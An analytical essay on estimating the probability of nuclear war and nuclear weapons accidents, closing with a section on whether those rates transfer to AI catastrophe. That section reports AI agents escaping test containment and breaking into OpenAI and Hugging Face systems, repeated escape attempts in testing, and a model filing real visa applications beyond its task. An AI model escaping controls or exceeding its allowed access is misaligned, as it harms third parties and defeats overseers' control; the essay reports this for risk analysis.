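In the model, an alarm in calm times counts as serious only if both satellites and radar confirm it. During a crisis, an alarm from one kind of sensor can be enough if officers can't explain it before the time to decide runs out. That time ranges from half an hour for a missile fired from the other side of the world to almost nothing for one fired from a submarine near the coast.

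Barrett and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of the inputs. The median chance of inadvertent war was 0.9 percent a year, and the mean was 2 percent. The 90 percent interval ran from 0.02 to 7 percent, a 350-fold range. In a second version, which assumes that leaders never believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 percent. A comparison of the two versions suggests that crises produce about half of the risk in the main one but take up less than 0.2 percent of the time, which would make a day of crisis several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

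Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about four inputs: how long leaders have to decide, how many serious alarms occur each year, whether an apparent attack comes from land-based missiles or submarines, and how likely a leader is to launch. Uncertainty about terrorism adds little because the other alarms are much more frequent.

There is almost no data on how likely a leader is to launch after a warning. Barrett and colleagues know of only one occasion on which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a warning, the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995. For failures that have never happened, they use the same starting assumption as the rule of succession. With one warning and no launch, this gives an average probability of launch of one in three, with a 90 percent range from 3 to 78 percent.

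If there have been fewer false alarms than Barrett and colleagues assume, the estimated risk falls, but proportionally less than the number of alarms. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that officers stop them before they reach a leader, so the model assigns each remaining alarm a higher chance of getting through.

The alarm figures were 30 years old in 2013, and the model assumes that Russian systems work much like American ones. Barrett and colleagues think their figures for crises and terrorism are probably too high, but also that they left out many ways the system could fail.

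### Counting only the worst incidents

A simpler method is to pick the few most dangerous incidents and estimate how often such incidents occur. *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves, 2019) uses only two, the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and the Soviet false alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983. Graves counts from the Cuban crisis, so he has one new incident in the 57 years to 2019 and estimates an average gap of 57 years. He then assumes that each such incident has about a 30 to 60 percent chance of leading to nuclear war.

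Graves reports an 11 percent chance of nuclear war in 40 years, or about 0.3 percent a year. His stated inputs imply more than twice that probability. He assumes an average escalation probability of 44 percent, and dividing that by 57 years gives 0.8 percent a year, or about 27 percent over 40 years.

The choice of incidents matters even more than the arithmetic. Counting a third incident since 1962 would double the rate, and excluding the 1983 alarm would leave no incidents after the Cuban crisis. It is also doubtful whether the 1983 alarm is comparable to the Cuban crisis, since Petrov had no power to launch missiles.

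Graves also lists Carl Lundgren's 2013 estimate, which works out to 1.4 percent a year, or a 63 percent chance of at least one nuclear war in 70 years. According to Baum and colleagues, Lundgren was estimating how likely nuclear war had been in past decades. His figure is therefore a forecast only if the future resembles the Cold War.

### Testing the models against the quiet years

All of the central estimates are compatible with the absence of nuclear war so far. At Lundgren's rate, the world had about a one in three chance of avoiding nuclear war from the first Soviet test in 1949 to 2026. At the median rate from Barrett and colleagues, the chance of avoiding an inadvertent nuclear war since 1975, when they assume the present warning systems came into use, is 63 percent.

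The record is strong evidence against the top of their range, because at 7 percent a year the chance of 51 years without nuclear war is only 2.5 percent. Barrett and colleagues ran a similar test on the 37 years to 2012 and found that it could reject only a best estimate above 8 percent. They concede that many readers would consider even 8 percent far too high to be a useful limit.

A forecaster can do better by starting from a model and updating on the historical record than by simply accepting or rejecting the model. The example below reduces the range from Barrett and colleagues to three possible annual rates, weighted to average about 2 percent, which is close to their mean.

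| Annual risk | Weight from the model | Chance of 51 quiet years | Weight after the quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 percent | 25 percent | 99 percent | 43.5 percent |
| 0.9 percent | 50 percent | 63 percent | 55.4 percent |
| 7 percent | 25 percent | 2.5 percent | 1.1 percent |

Each rate's final weight is its starting weight multiplied by the chance of 51 quiet years at that rate, rescaled so the three weights add up to 100 percent. The average risk falls from 2.2 to 0.6 percent a year, almost entirely because the 7 percent rate now has little weight. The quiet years only slightly change the relative weights of the two lower rates, so the choice between them still depends on the close calls.

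This update somewhat overstates the fall. The model already uses the fact that no alarm has led to a launch, so the forecaster counts part of that evidence twice. Hellman's calculation mostly avoids this because he bases the chance of escalation on what participants said about the danger, not on the crisis's peaceful end.

### The step nobody has observed

The main objection to all these models is that they rely on a guess about the chance of the final step, because no nuclear-armed state has ever fired a nuclear weapon at another. With Concorde, an analyst could have used data on fires on other aircraft. For nuclear war, Hellman suggests using war games that ended in nuclear war and earlier failures of deterrence, such as the outbreak of the First World War. These are poor substitutes, because players in a war game face no real danger and the leaders of 1914 did not expect their cities to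 be destroyed within an hour.

Two of Hellman's own illustrations show how little evidence is available, since each bases a probability on a sample of two people. He considers 25 percent a reasonable figure for the chance that the submarine B-59 would have fired its nuclear torpedo, since one of two officers reportedly wanted to. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American superior's order that might have led to combat with Russian troops. Hellman offers 50 percent as a rough first estimate of the chance that the British general would have obeyed, because one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking.

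It is also unclear whether a close call should raise or lower a forecaster's estimate of the risk. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss. A coin that teeters on its edge before landing safely is evidence that it could have fallen the other way. But each time a barrier to war holds, that is also evidence that the barrier works. Williams and colleagues asked experts how an accidental nuclear detonation before 2030 would change their forecasts of the risk of a later catastrophe. About half would raise their forecasts, while others would lower them because the shock might prompt governments to act.

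A close call raises the estimated rate of crises but lowers the estimated chance that each one goes nuclear. Suppose there has been one major crisis in 66 years and it ended without nuclear use. The rule of succession puts the chance that the next one goes nuclear at 1/3, so the annual risk is 1/66 × 1/3, or 0.5 percent. If historians then discover a second crisis that was just as serious, the rate of crises doubles but the chance per crisis falls to 1/4, and the annual risk rises to 0.8 percent. With ten such crises it would be 1.3 percent. Each additional crisis raises the estimate by less than the one before, and the total never exceeds 1/66, or 1.5 percent. To justify a higher figure, a forecaster needs evidence that the barriers to nuclear use held only by luck, which historians dispute.

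Baum and colleagues accept the objection for now. Their 2018 model describes 14 ways a nuclear war could start, but they decline to assign probabilities because the numbers would require considerable guesswork and would probably be quite wrong. Two members of the group, Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett, had helped produce the 0.9 percent estimate five years earlier. Graves disagrees. He argues that people who refuse to speculate end up acting as if the risk were negligible, and that this is itself an unrealistic speculation.

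### Whether an order of magnitude is enough

Hellman (2020) replies that policy needs only a rough figure. He made this case in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, which he addressed to the National Academies for a study Congress had ordered. He estimates the annual risk only to the nearest power of ten. A risk of 10 percent a year is almost certainly too high, because the chance of surviving 60 years at that rate is less than 1 in 500. A risk of 0.1 percent seems too low to him, because it would mean that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. That leaves 1 percent, meaning anything from about 0.3 to 3 percent.

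The argument against 10 percent is sound, but the argument against 0.1 percent again depends on the disputed step. Hellman reasons that 1,000 years would bring about 15 crises as serious as the Cuban one, and that at least one would probably end in nuclear war. The chance of at least one war would be 79 percent if each crisis had a 10 percent chance of causing one, but only 14 percent with Bundy's 1 percent. Hellman says most of the roughly 1,000 people he has informally asked agree with both his limits, but this shows only that they share his intuition.

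His reply still works for deciding whether to reduce the risk. Even 0.1 percent a year adds up to almost a 10 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war in a century. Anyone who finds that intolerable has reason to reduce the risk whether the true figure is 0.1 or 1 percent. The rough figure is less help in choosing how to reduce it. Barrett and colleagues estimate that inadvertent war would be about a third as likely if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, but a factor of three is lost in rounding to the nearest power of ten. Leaders in a crisis may care about differences of that size. The Carnegie Endowment quotes former US secretary of state Antony Blinken on American caution over arming Ukraine. He said that even a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use from 5 to 15 percent was as serious as anything could be.

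The danger also varies over time, which a constant annual figure doesn't reflect. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares the risk before the invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing it every year. With one bullet in six chambers, the annual risk rises from 1.1 to 17 percent.

### Asking experts for the final figure

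Surveys ask people directly for the probability of nuclear war, without estimating each step that leads from a close call to war. In a 2024 survey for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, Williams and colleagues asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. To qualify as experts, participants needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The researchers recruited them by emailing 514 specialists and advertising through professional networks. The typical participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires, one about how a catastrophe might happen and the other about policies to prevent it.

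The experts' median forecast of 5 percent works out to about 0.25 percent a year, and the superforecasters' median of 1 percent to about 0.05 percent a year. Answers varied widely within each group, with the middle half running from 1 to 18.5 percent for experts and from 0.15 to 2.3 percent for superforecasters. A separate sample of 401 members of the public gave a median of 10 percent.

Nobody can score these forecasts until 2045 unless a catastrophe comes first. As an early check, the researchers asked participants to predict the median expert's answer. This tests how well participants know the field's opinions, but only indirectly how well they know the risk. Averaging the survey with the rule of succession would also count some evidence twice, because participants with low forecasts often cited the same absence of nuclear use since 1945 that the rule relies on.

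The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 workshops asked experts about each link in a chain. The 36 participants considered imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea, each of which began with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of moving from one threshold to the next:

- another 100 deaths
- a nuclear alert by the adversary
- nuclear use by the adversary in the region
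- nuclear use by the United States
- a nuclear attack on an American state

Small disagreements about each step in such a chain multiply into large disagreements about the whole. Putting every step at 10 percent gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack on an American state, while putting every step at 1 percent gives 1 in 10 billion. For one of the Chinese crises, the participants' estimates differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If that crisis were repeated every second, an attack on an American state would take about 11 seconds on average under the highest estimate and more than 2,000 times the present age of the universe under the lowest.

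The Carnegie Endowment attributes this spread to real ignorance of how crises escalate, not to the method. Nuclear specialists, country experts and professional forecasters did not differ consistently in their estimates. The workshops produced no annual probability because nobody estimated how often such crises would begin. Their results do suggest that Hellman's range of 10 to 50 percent is too narrow. He treats everything between the start of a crisis and the first nuclear explosion as one step, which hides the disagreements that the workshops exposed.

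### The estimates side by side

The table converts each estimate to an annual figure. The 2005 entry is a survey by Senator Richard Lugar. Barrett and colleagues took their terrorism figures from it but suspect that its design biased the answers upwards.

| Source | Event | Percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 method | First nuclear use in a crisis over Cuba | 0.2 to 1 |
| Hellman, 2008 method | Full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba | 0.02 to 0.5 |
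| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war from any cause | About 1 (0.3 to 3) |
| Barrett and colleagues | Inadvertent US-Russian nuclear war | 0.9 (0.02 to 7) |
| Lundgren, as listed by Graves | Nuclear war in past decades | 1.4 |
| Graves | Nuclear war after an incident like those of 1962 and 1983 | 0.3 as reported, 0.8 from his inputs |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere within ten years | 2.2 |
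| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.25 |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.05 |
| Rule of succession | Any nuclear use in war | 1.2 |

Much of the variation comes from differing definitions. A single weapon used at sea would count as nuclear use but would cause far fewer than 10 million deaths, so the survey figures should be lower than most of the others. Hellman's 2020 figure for full-scale war is higher than his entire earlier range, partly because it covers every cause and partly because he no longer chooses low values to avoid seeming alarmist.

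Williams and colleagues also asked for the chance of an inadvertent nuclear detonation before 2030, using Barrett and colleagues' definition, so the answers are nearly comparable with the model's. The median expert said 1.3 percent and the median superforecaster 0.1 percent, or roughly 0.2 and 0.02 percent a year. The experts' figure is about a quarter of the model's median and the superforecasters' about a fiftieth, even though the question covered every nuclear-armed state and should have drawn higher answers than one about the United States and Russia alone. The most likely reason is that both groups doubt a leader would launch on a warning alone, whereas the model's estimate is based on only one such decision and so allows a large chance that the next leader would.

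## Accidents with nuclear weapons as a safety record

The US Defense Department lists 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In several, a bomb burned or its conventional explosive went off, but none caused a nuclear explosion. Unlike nuclear war, these accidents happened often enough for forecasters to estimate a rate.

### What the official list counts

The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the department's summaries along with its definition. An unexpected event counts as an accident if it leads to any of the following:

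- a launch or use of a weapon that could start a war
- a nuclear detonation
- the burning or non-nuclear explosion of a weapon or a radioactive part of one
- radioactive contamination
- the loss or theft of a weapon, including dropping it from an aircraft to save the crew
- a hazard to the public, actual or implied

The military calls such an accident a broken arrow if it creates no risk of war, and a Nucflash if it does. The definition does not depend on how close the accident came to causing a nuclear explosion. Eric Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of nuclear weapons safety, said in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023) that 16 of the 32 accidents could not have caused one, in some cases because the bomb was not fully assembled and in others because it contained no nuclear material.

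According to *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014), the department's official count of accidents rose from 17 in 1968 to 27 by 1977 and 32 in 1980. Only one accident on the present list happened after 1968, so nearly all of the growth came from officials finding or reclassifying older events. They also removed two events from the list. In one, a small rocket on a Titan missile fired in its silo without damaging anything, and in the other, a warhead fell eight feet aboard a ship and was dented.

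Several serious events are still missing from the official list. In January 1961 burning fuel engulfed a hydrogen bomb under a fighter at Lakenheath, an American base in England, and the American and British governments denied it. Four Thor missile launches failed at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* describes a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons that burned for three hours in North Dakota in 1980. According to a Newsweek report cited by the Center for Defense Information, officials told President Kennedy soon after he took office in January 1961 that there had been more than 60 accidents, including two accidental launches of anti-aircraft missiles with nuclear warheads. The official list has 21 accidents up to then and no launches.

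Maggelet and Oskins put the American total at about 66. They use the department's 1957 definition, which also covered major mechanical damage to a weapon.

### Why another count reaches 1,200

A 1970 study for Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, gives a far larger figure. It found that at least 1,200 nuclear weapons had been in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968, according to Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013), another interview with Schlosser.

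The study counted weapons rather than events, but this explains little of its difference from the official list, because the 30 accidents listed up to March 1968 involved only about 45 weapons. Most of the difference comes from the study's lower threshold for what to include. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes a task group that Sandia formed in 1968 to define the abnormal conditions a weapon might meet, and the study's figure probably comes from that group's report. A bomb that fell off a truck was useful evidence for that purpose even if nobody had been in danger.

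A declassified Pentagon document that Schlosser obtained describes about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967. Many were trivial, but in one an aircraft carrier's lift crushed a missile, and in another corrosion set off explosive bolts that blew the warhead off a Jupiter missile.

### Goldsboro, Palomares, Thule and Damascus

| Accident | What failed | What held | What escaped |
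|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, North Carolina, January 1961 | A B-52 broke up in the air, which began the arming of both its bombs | A switch set to "safe" on one bomb; an incomplete arming sequence on the other | No detectable radiation, though some uranium remains buried |
| Palomares, Spain, January 1966 | A B-52 collided with the tanker refuelling it | Explosives in two of its four bombs went off, but without a nuclear explosion | Plutonium, over farmland |
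| Thule, Greenland, January 1968 | A cabin fire forced a B-52's crew to bail out, and it crashed on sea ice | Explosives in all four bombs went off, but without a nuclear explosion | Plutonium, over the ice |
| Damascus, Arkansas, September 1980 | A dropped wrench socket pierced a fuel tank on a Titan II missile | The warhead stayed intact | Nothing radioactive |

Goldsboro probably came closest to a nuclear explosion. Each bomb had a yield of about 4 megatons, roughly 300 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that, as the aircraft broke up, it pulled out safety pins that a crew member normally had to release. One bomb then behaved much as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. Its parachute opened and its battery came on, but its arm/safe switch was still set to "safe". The other bomb's parachute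 failed, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts.

Experts still disagree about how close the first bomb came to a nuclear detonation. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016) quotes Stevens, a retired Sandia safety engineer, who said that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that "all but one switch operated, and that one switch prevented the nuclear detonation". The second description is more worrying because switches of the same type had failed in other incidents.

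At Palomares and Thule, the main harm was contamination. American teams shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation from Palomares to the United States, and part of the area is still fenced off. The Navy took 80 days to recover a bomb from the Mediterranean. At Thule, the clean-up removed about 6,700 cubic metres of ice, snow, water and debris. At Damascus, fuel vapour exploded more than eight hours after the socket fell. The blast killed one airman, injured 21 others and threw the warhead about 200 yards.

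### Accidents per year and per weapon

The official list averages about one accident a year from 1950 to 1980, but the rate fell steeply over that period. The table's weapon-year counts are based on the government's declassified figures for the size of the American stockpile.

| Period | Accidents | Per year | Weapon-years | Accidents per million weapon-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1959 | 19 | 1.9 | 36,000 | 530 |
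| 1960 to 1969 | 12 | 1.2 | 275,000 | 44 |
| 1970 to 1980 | 1 | 0.1 | 286,000 | 3.5 |
| Whole period | 32 | 1.0 | 597,000 | 54 |

The number of accidents per year fell by about a third between the 1950s and the 1960s, while the number per weapon each year fell to a twelfth of its earlier level. The stockpile grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 31,000 in the mid-1960s, and most of the new weapons sat in storage or on missiles. Weapon-years are therefore a poor unit for measuring the accident rate. Hours in the air would be better, since 27 of the 32 accidents involved aircraft, but nobody has published that figure.

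Sandia's count gives much higher rates. In an average year, about 66 weapons, or about one in 220, were involved in significant incidents.

### What zero detonations can show

The 95 percent upper bound used earlier for years without nuclear war also works for accidents, if each accident is equally likely to cause a nuclear detonation, independently of the others. With zero detonations in 32 accidents, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/32), or about 9 percent per accident. With zero detonations among 1,200 weapons, it is about 0.25 percent per weapon. If only the 16 accidents that could have caused a detonation count, the bound is 17 percent per accident.

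Using the larger count hardly changes the yearly risk. Between 1950 and March 1968, 30 accidents, each with at most a 9.5 percent chance of detonation, allow for just under three detonations, and 1,200 weapons with at most a 0.25 percent chance each allow for three. Adding minor incidents lowers the chance per incident and raises the number of incidents in the same proportion. A forecaster who multiplies the 0.25 percent from Sandia's count by the official rate of one accident a year would get a risk that is far too low.

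Treating the accidents as equal is doubtful. A bomb that falls four feet from a truck provides almost no evidence about a bomb in a crashing aircraft. The outcomes also aren't independent, because both Goldsboro bombs went through the same crash, and a hidden flaw in a common switch would have affected every weapon that used it. Engineers also changed the weapons after accidents, so the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident was different in 1980 than in 1961.

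The record is also far too short to show whether the weapons are as safe as their designers intend. To show with the same confidence that an accident has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear detonation, the United States would need about three million accidents without one.

### How engineers made the weapons safer

With early bombs, crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until they needed it, so a crash could set off only the conventional explosive. In the late 1950s the United States began to replace these bombs with sealed-pit weapons, which had the nuclear material permanently inside. The new weapons were ready for immediate use, but an accident could now scatter plutonium or, in principle, cause a nuclear explosion.

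The main protection against that is one-point safety. Implosion has to be even, so if the explosives in a one-point safe weapon go off at any single point, as they would in a fire or crash, they blow the weapon apart without a nuclear explosion. This happened to the six bombs whose explosives went off at Palomares and Thule. One-point safety doesn't help if stray electricity reaches the firing system, because that would set off all the detonators together, as in normal use.

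After Thule the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. The Defense Department gave the accidents as one reason, along with the cost and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons, also rewrote the safety standard. Requirements had typically set the chance of an accidental detonation at one in a million without saying one in a million of what. Walske pointed out that, if this meant each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would have a 1 in 100 chance of a detonation, which no politician could accept. Stevens reproduces the new limits:

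- one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime, in normal storage and operation
- one in a million each time a warhead is in an accident or other abnormal conditions

For 10,000 warheads, the first limit allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of a detonation over their whole lifetime. If 66 weapons a year were in accidents, as in Sandia's count, the second limit would allow a chance of about 1 in 15,000 every year.

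Engineers had no way to prove that a weapon met these limits. Stevens, who took charge of Sandia's new safety department that year, had seen contractors put the chance of a failure as low as 1 in 100 billion without any data to support it. He asked for a design whose safety could be judged by testing its parts. His staff had one by mid-1969, which Reese describes in *DoD nuclear mishaps*. A barrier around the firing system keeps out stray electricity. Current can pass through it only by way of "strong links", switches that close only when they receive a signal that a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate. Next to them are "weak links", parts that are essential for detonation and fail early in a fire or crash. A fire should therefore disable the weapon before it damages the strong links enough to let current through.

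Tests at Sandia soon showed that this was necessary, because the plastic insulation around circuits chars in a fire and begins to conduct electricity. Current could then reach parts that a circuit diagram showed as isolated. One test result led managers to halt production of a warhead and recall those already made. Later weapons also use a less sensitive explosive that should not go off in a fire or on impact, which makes another accident like the one at Palomares less likely.

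### Why reported accidents fell

Safer designs can't explain most of the fall in accidents, because they came too late. In the mid-1970s Sandia found that four types of weapon in service needed urgent attention, and all four were still a concern in 1986. Another older warhead stayed on alert bombers until 1990, when the defence secretary banned the practice in peacetime (National Security Archive, 2022). Yet the list has only one accident after 1968. Safer weapon designs also do more to limit the effects of a crash than to prevent one.

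A reduction in flights with nuclear weapons fits the dates much better. Most of the aircraft accidents happened while crews were moving weapons between bases or flying on airborne alert, which ended in 1968. According to Nukestrat's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents*, Air Force bombers no longer fly with live nuclear weapons, although cargo aircraft and trucks still carry warheads.

Secrecy accounts for some of the fall, but it's hard to say how much. Of the 28 extra accidents that Maggelet and Oskins list, only one certainly happened after March 1967, a leak of radioactive gas at a Texas weapons plant in 1989. This matches the official trend, but it may only reflect a lack of documents, because the Pentagon's long list of incidents also stops in March 1967.

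The fall in the accident rate is still too large for secrecy to explain easily. The United States has added roughly half a million weapon-years since 1980, and at the rate of the 1960s it would have had more than 20 further accidents. It could have hidden a fire on a remote base, but probably not 20 accidents, many of which would have been crashes that left wreckage and casualties.

### Normal accidents or high reliability

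Two theories of dangerous technology explain this record differently. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that serious accidents are "normal", meaning inevitable in the long run, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and in a tightly coupled one they spread before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity and encourage people to take more risks. High reliability theorists, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that organisations can run hazardous systems almost without serious accidents if leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from small mistakes. Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in a 1993 book and thought the evidence favoured Perrow.

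The outcome favours the optimists, because the United States has built almost 70,000 nuclear weapons without an accidental nuclear detonation. It also changed its practices after accidents. For example, a single fault in the bomb rack was enough to release the bombs that fell from aircraft over New Mexico in 1957 and South Carolina in 1958. Later racks had a lock that crews could open only by setting separate switches.

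Goldsboro illustrates Perrow's point. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of accidental detonation negligible, partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate before a weapon could detonate. If four barriers each fail one time in 100 and their failures are independent, all four will fail together once in 100 million times. In 1961 a single crash defeated three of the four safeguards on one bomb. Safety measures also had side effects. After the South Carolina accident, the Air Force ordered crews to lock their bombs in place, which prevented accidental drops but made it more likely that a bomb would still be aboard in a crash.

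The record also suggests that the organisation did not learn reliably from its mistakes. Stevens and Robert Peurifoy, Sandia's leading safety engineers, did not see the Pentagon's list of 1,000 incidents until Schlosser showed it to them decades later. In the 1950s the laboratories did not know that the Air Force was loading bombs onto aircraft for ground alert. When Sandia warned in 1974 that seven air-delivered weapons needed repair or retirement, Pentagon officials mostly delayed, and some reacted angrily to a display of burnt components. Leaders also did not always put safety first. A 1959 Sandia study called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because the weapons had to be ready for use.

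On balance, Perrow's theory describes how the accidents happened better than its rival. But it gives no rate, so decades without a detonation can't refute it. Both theories underweight the physical design of the weapons. In about half of the listed accidents, a nuclear explosion was impossible because the bomb was incomplete or had no nuclear material in it. At Palomares and Thule, one-point safety worked without anyone having to act. These protections didn't depend on a well-run organisation once the accident had begun, but the switch at Goldsboro did, because someone had to leave it in the right position.

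Human error has continued since the last listed accident. In 2007 the Air Force flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, and they sat unguarded for hours. Several layers of checks had failed together, but the event isn't on the list because nothing burned or leaked.

### Other countries

Almost all of these figures are for American weapons. Maggelet and Oskins know of six accidents with Soviet weapons, four of them on submarines, and none with British weapons. The Soviet stockpile eventually grew larger than the American one ever was, so if there were really only six accidents, the Soviet record was remarkably good. The Soviet Union may have flown armed bombers less often, but missing records are a more likely explanation for most of the difference. Schlosser suspects that the country had many more accidents, given its poor industrial safety. There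 is no count for China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, so their accident rates can't be calculated.

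## Whether nuclear accident and war figures say anything about AI catastrophe

A forecaster who wants to apply a nuclear rate to AI first has to decide which AI event corresponds to the nuclear one. Use in war, close calls and accidents each have several possible AI counterparts, and the count can range from zero to tens of thousands depending on which one the forecaster chooses.

### What would count as use, a close call or an accident

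The AI counterpart to nuclear use could be defined as broadly as any use of AI in combat, which has already happened many times, or as narrowly as a permanent loss of human control over AI, which could happen only once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, uses a threshold between these two. It covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. No publicly known AI incident has clearly reached that level. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

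In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA proposed definitions for smaller events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A control incident happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break limits set by its operator. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but could foreseeably have become one.

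These terms don't correspond closely to "nuclear accident" and "nuclear close call", despite sounding similar. A nuclear close call nearly leads to war, while the agencies' near miss nearly leads to an incident, which may be minor. Their definition also excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. It doesn't cover the theft of a model by copying it, whereas the Pentagon's definition of a nuclear accident includes the theft of a weapon.

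The most serious AI incident so far is also hard to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls that isolated them, then broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board and were trying to do better on the test.

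This was clearly an accident, since an outside company, Hugging Face, suffered a break-in. It was a close call only if it could have led to a catastrophe. On the Soviet submarine B-59, the next step was to fire a nuclear torpedo, and the effects of that are roughly known. Nobody has described an equally definite path from the Hugging Face break-in to mass deaths.

The counts vary as widely as the definitions. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) covers two pauses that followed containment failures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* carries a notice that California has sued the company over at least 80 escapes from testing environments.

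| What counts | Number in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents above the 50-death or $1 billion threshold | None publicly known | |
| Pauses in OpenAI's training, by late September | 2 | Kahn |
| Escapes by OpenAI's agents, as California alleges | At least 80 | EconoTimes |
| Problematic actions under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic | Tens of thousands | Mills |

The largest number depends heavily on how much testing the companies do. Mills reports that Anthropic and others carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its testing environment 1.5 percent of the time. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the model couldn't complete the tasks in those experiments without escaping. But at that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts, and doubling the runs would double the attempts without making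 the model more dangerous. Nuclear accident counts have a milder version of this problem, since they vary with what officials chose to record.

### Four quiet years

The formulas that turn 81 years without nuclear use into an annual probability also work for AI, once a forecaster has chosen an event and a starting date. The table uses the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion and counts full years up to December 2026.

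| Starting point | Quiet years | Rule of succession | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 14 | 6 percent | 3 percent |
| Transformer, June 2017 | 9 | 9 percent | 5 percent |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 | 17 percent | 10 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 0 | 50 percent | 50 percent |

Counting from ChatGPT's release, the rule of succession gives 1/6 and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/5. Both formulas give 50 percent with no full years of data, as the last row shows, and four years without a catastrophe have lowered the estimates only to these figures. A sceptic whose starting assumption was equivalent to one catastrophe in 1,000 years would now estimate 1 in 1,004.

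The four years contain very little information. The chance that they would be quiet was 96 percent if the true risk was 1 percent a year and 66 percent if it was 10 percent, a likelihood ratio of less than 1.5 to one in favour of the lower figure. For the 81 nuclear years, the ratio is more than 2,000 to one. The 95 percent upper bound on the AI risk is 53 percent a year, which excludes very little.

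In August 1949, four years after Nagasaki, the same formula would have given a 17 percent annual risk of nuclear use. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since. This is weak evidence that the AI figure is also far too high, because it comes from a single technology, and people chose that technology as a comparison knowing that it had not yet ended in disaster.

Freitas-Groff counts inventions that once seemed threatening, rather than calendar years. None has caused human extinction, and using the Jeffreys prior, he estimates a 0.6 to 6.3 percent chance that the next one will. Much of that range comes from how he groups the inventions. He acknowledges that the estimates also depend heavily on the choice of prior.

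### Idle weapons and running systems

A nuclear weapon does nothing until someone decides to use it, and deterrence and the nuclear taboo give leaders reasons not to. AI systems run constantly, and agents take many actions that nobody has individually approved. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Nobody faced a decision about these filings that fear of the consequences could have influenced.

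The difference also affects how far a forecaster can trust a safety barrier. The switch that held at Goldsboro had to survive one crash, not a search for ways around it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. If a barrier fails once in 1,000 attempts, independently each time, the chance of at least one failure is about 3 percent over 32 attempts (the number of accidents on the official nuclear list) and nearly 100 percent over 10,000. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since an agent that finds a weakness can use it again.

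Nuclear use may not always require a human decision either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that an AI race could lead some states to automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. If that happened, AI would change the risk of nuclear war, and the 81 years without nuclear use would be a poorer guide even to that risk.

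### Whom retaliation would deter

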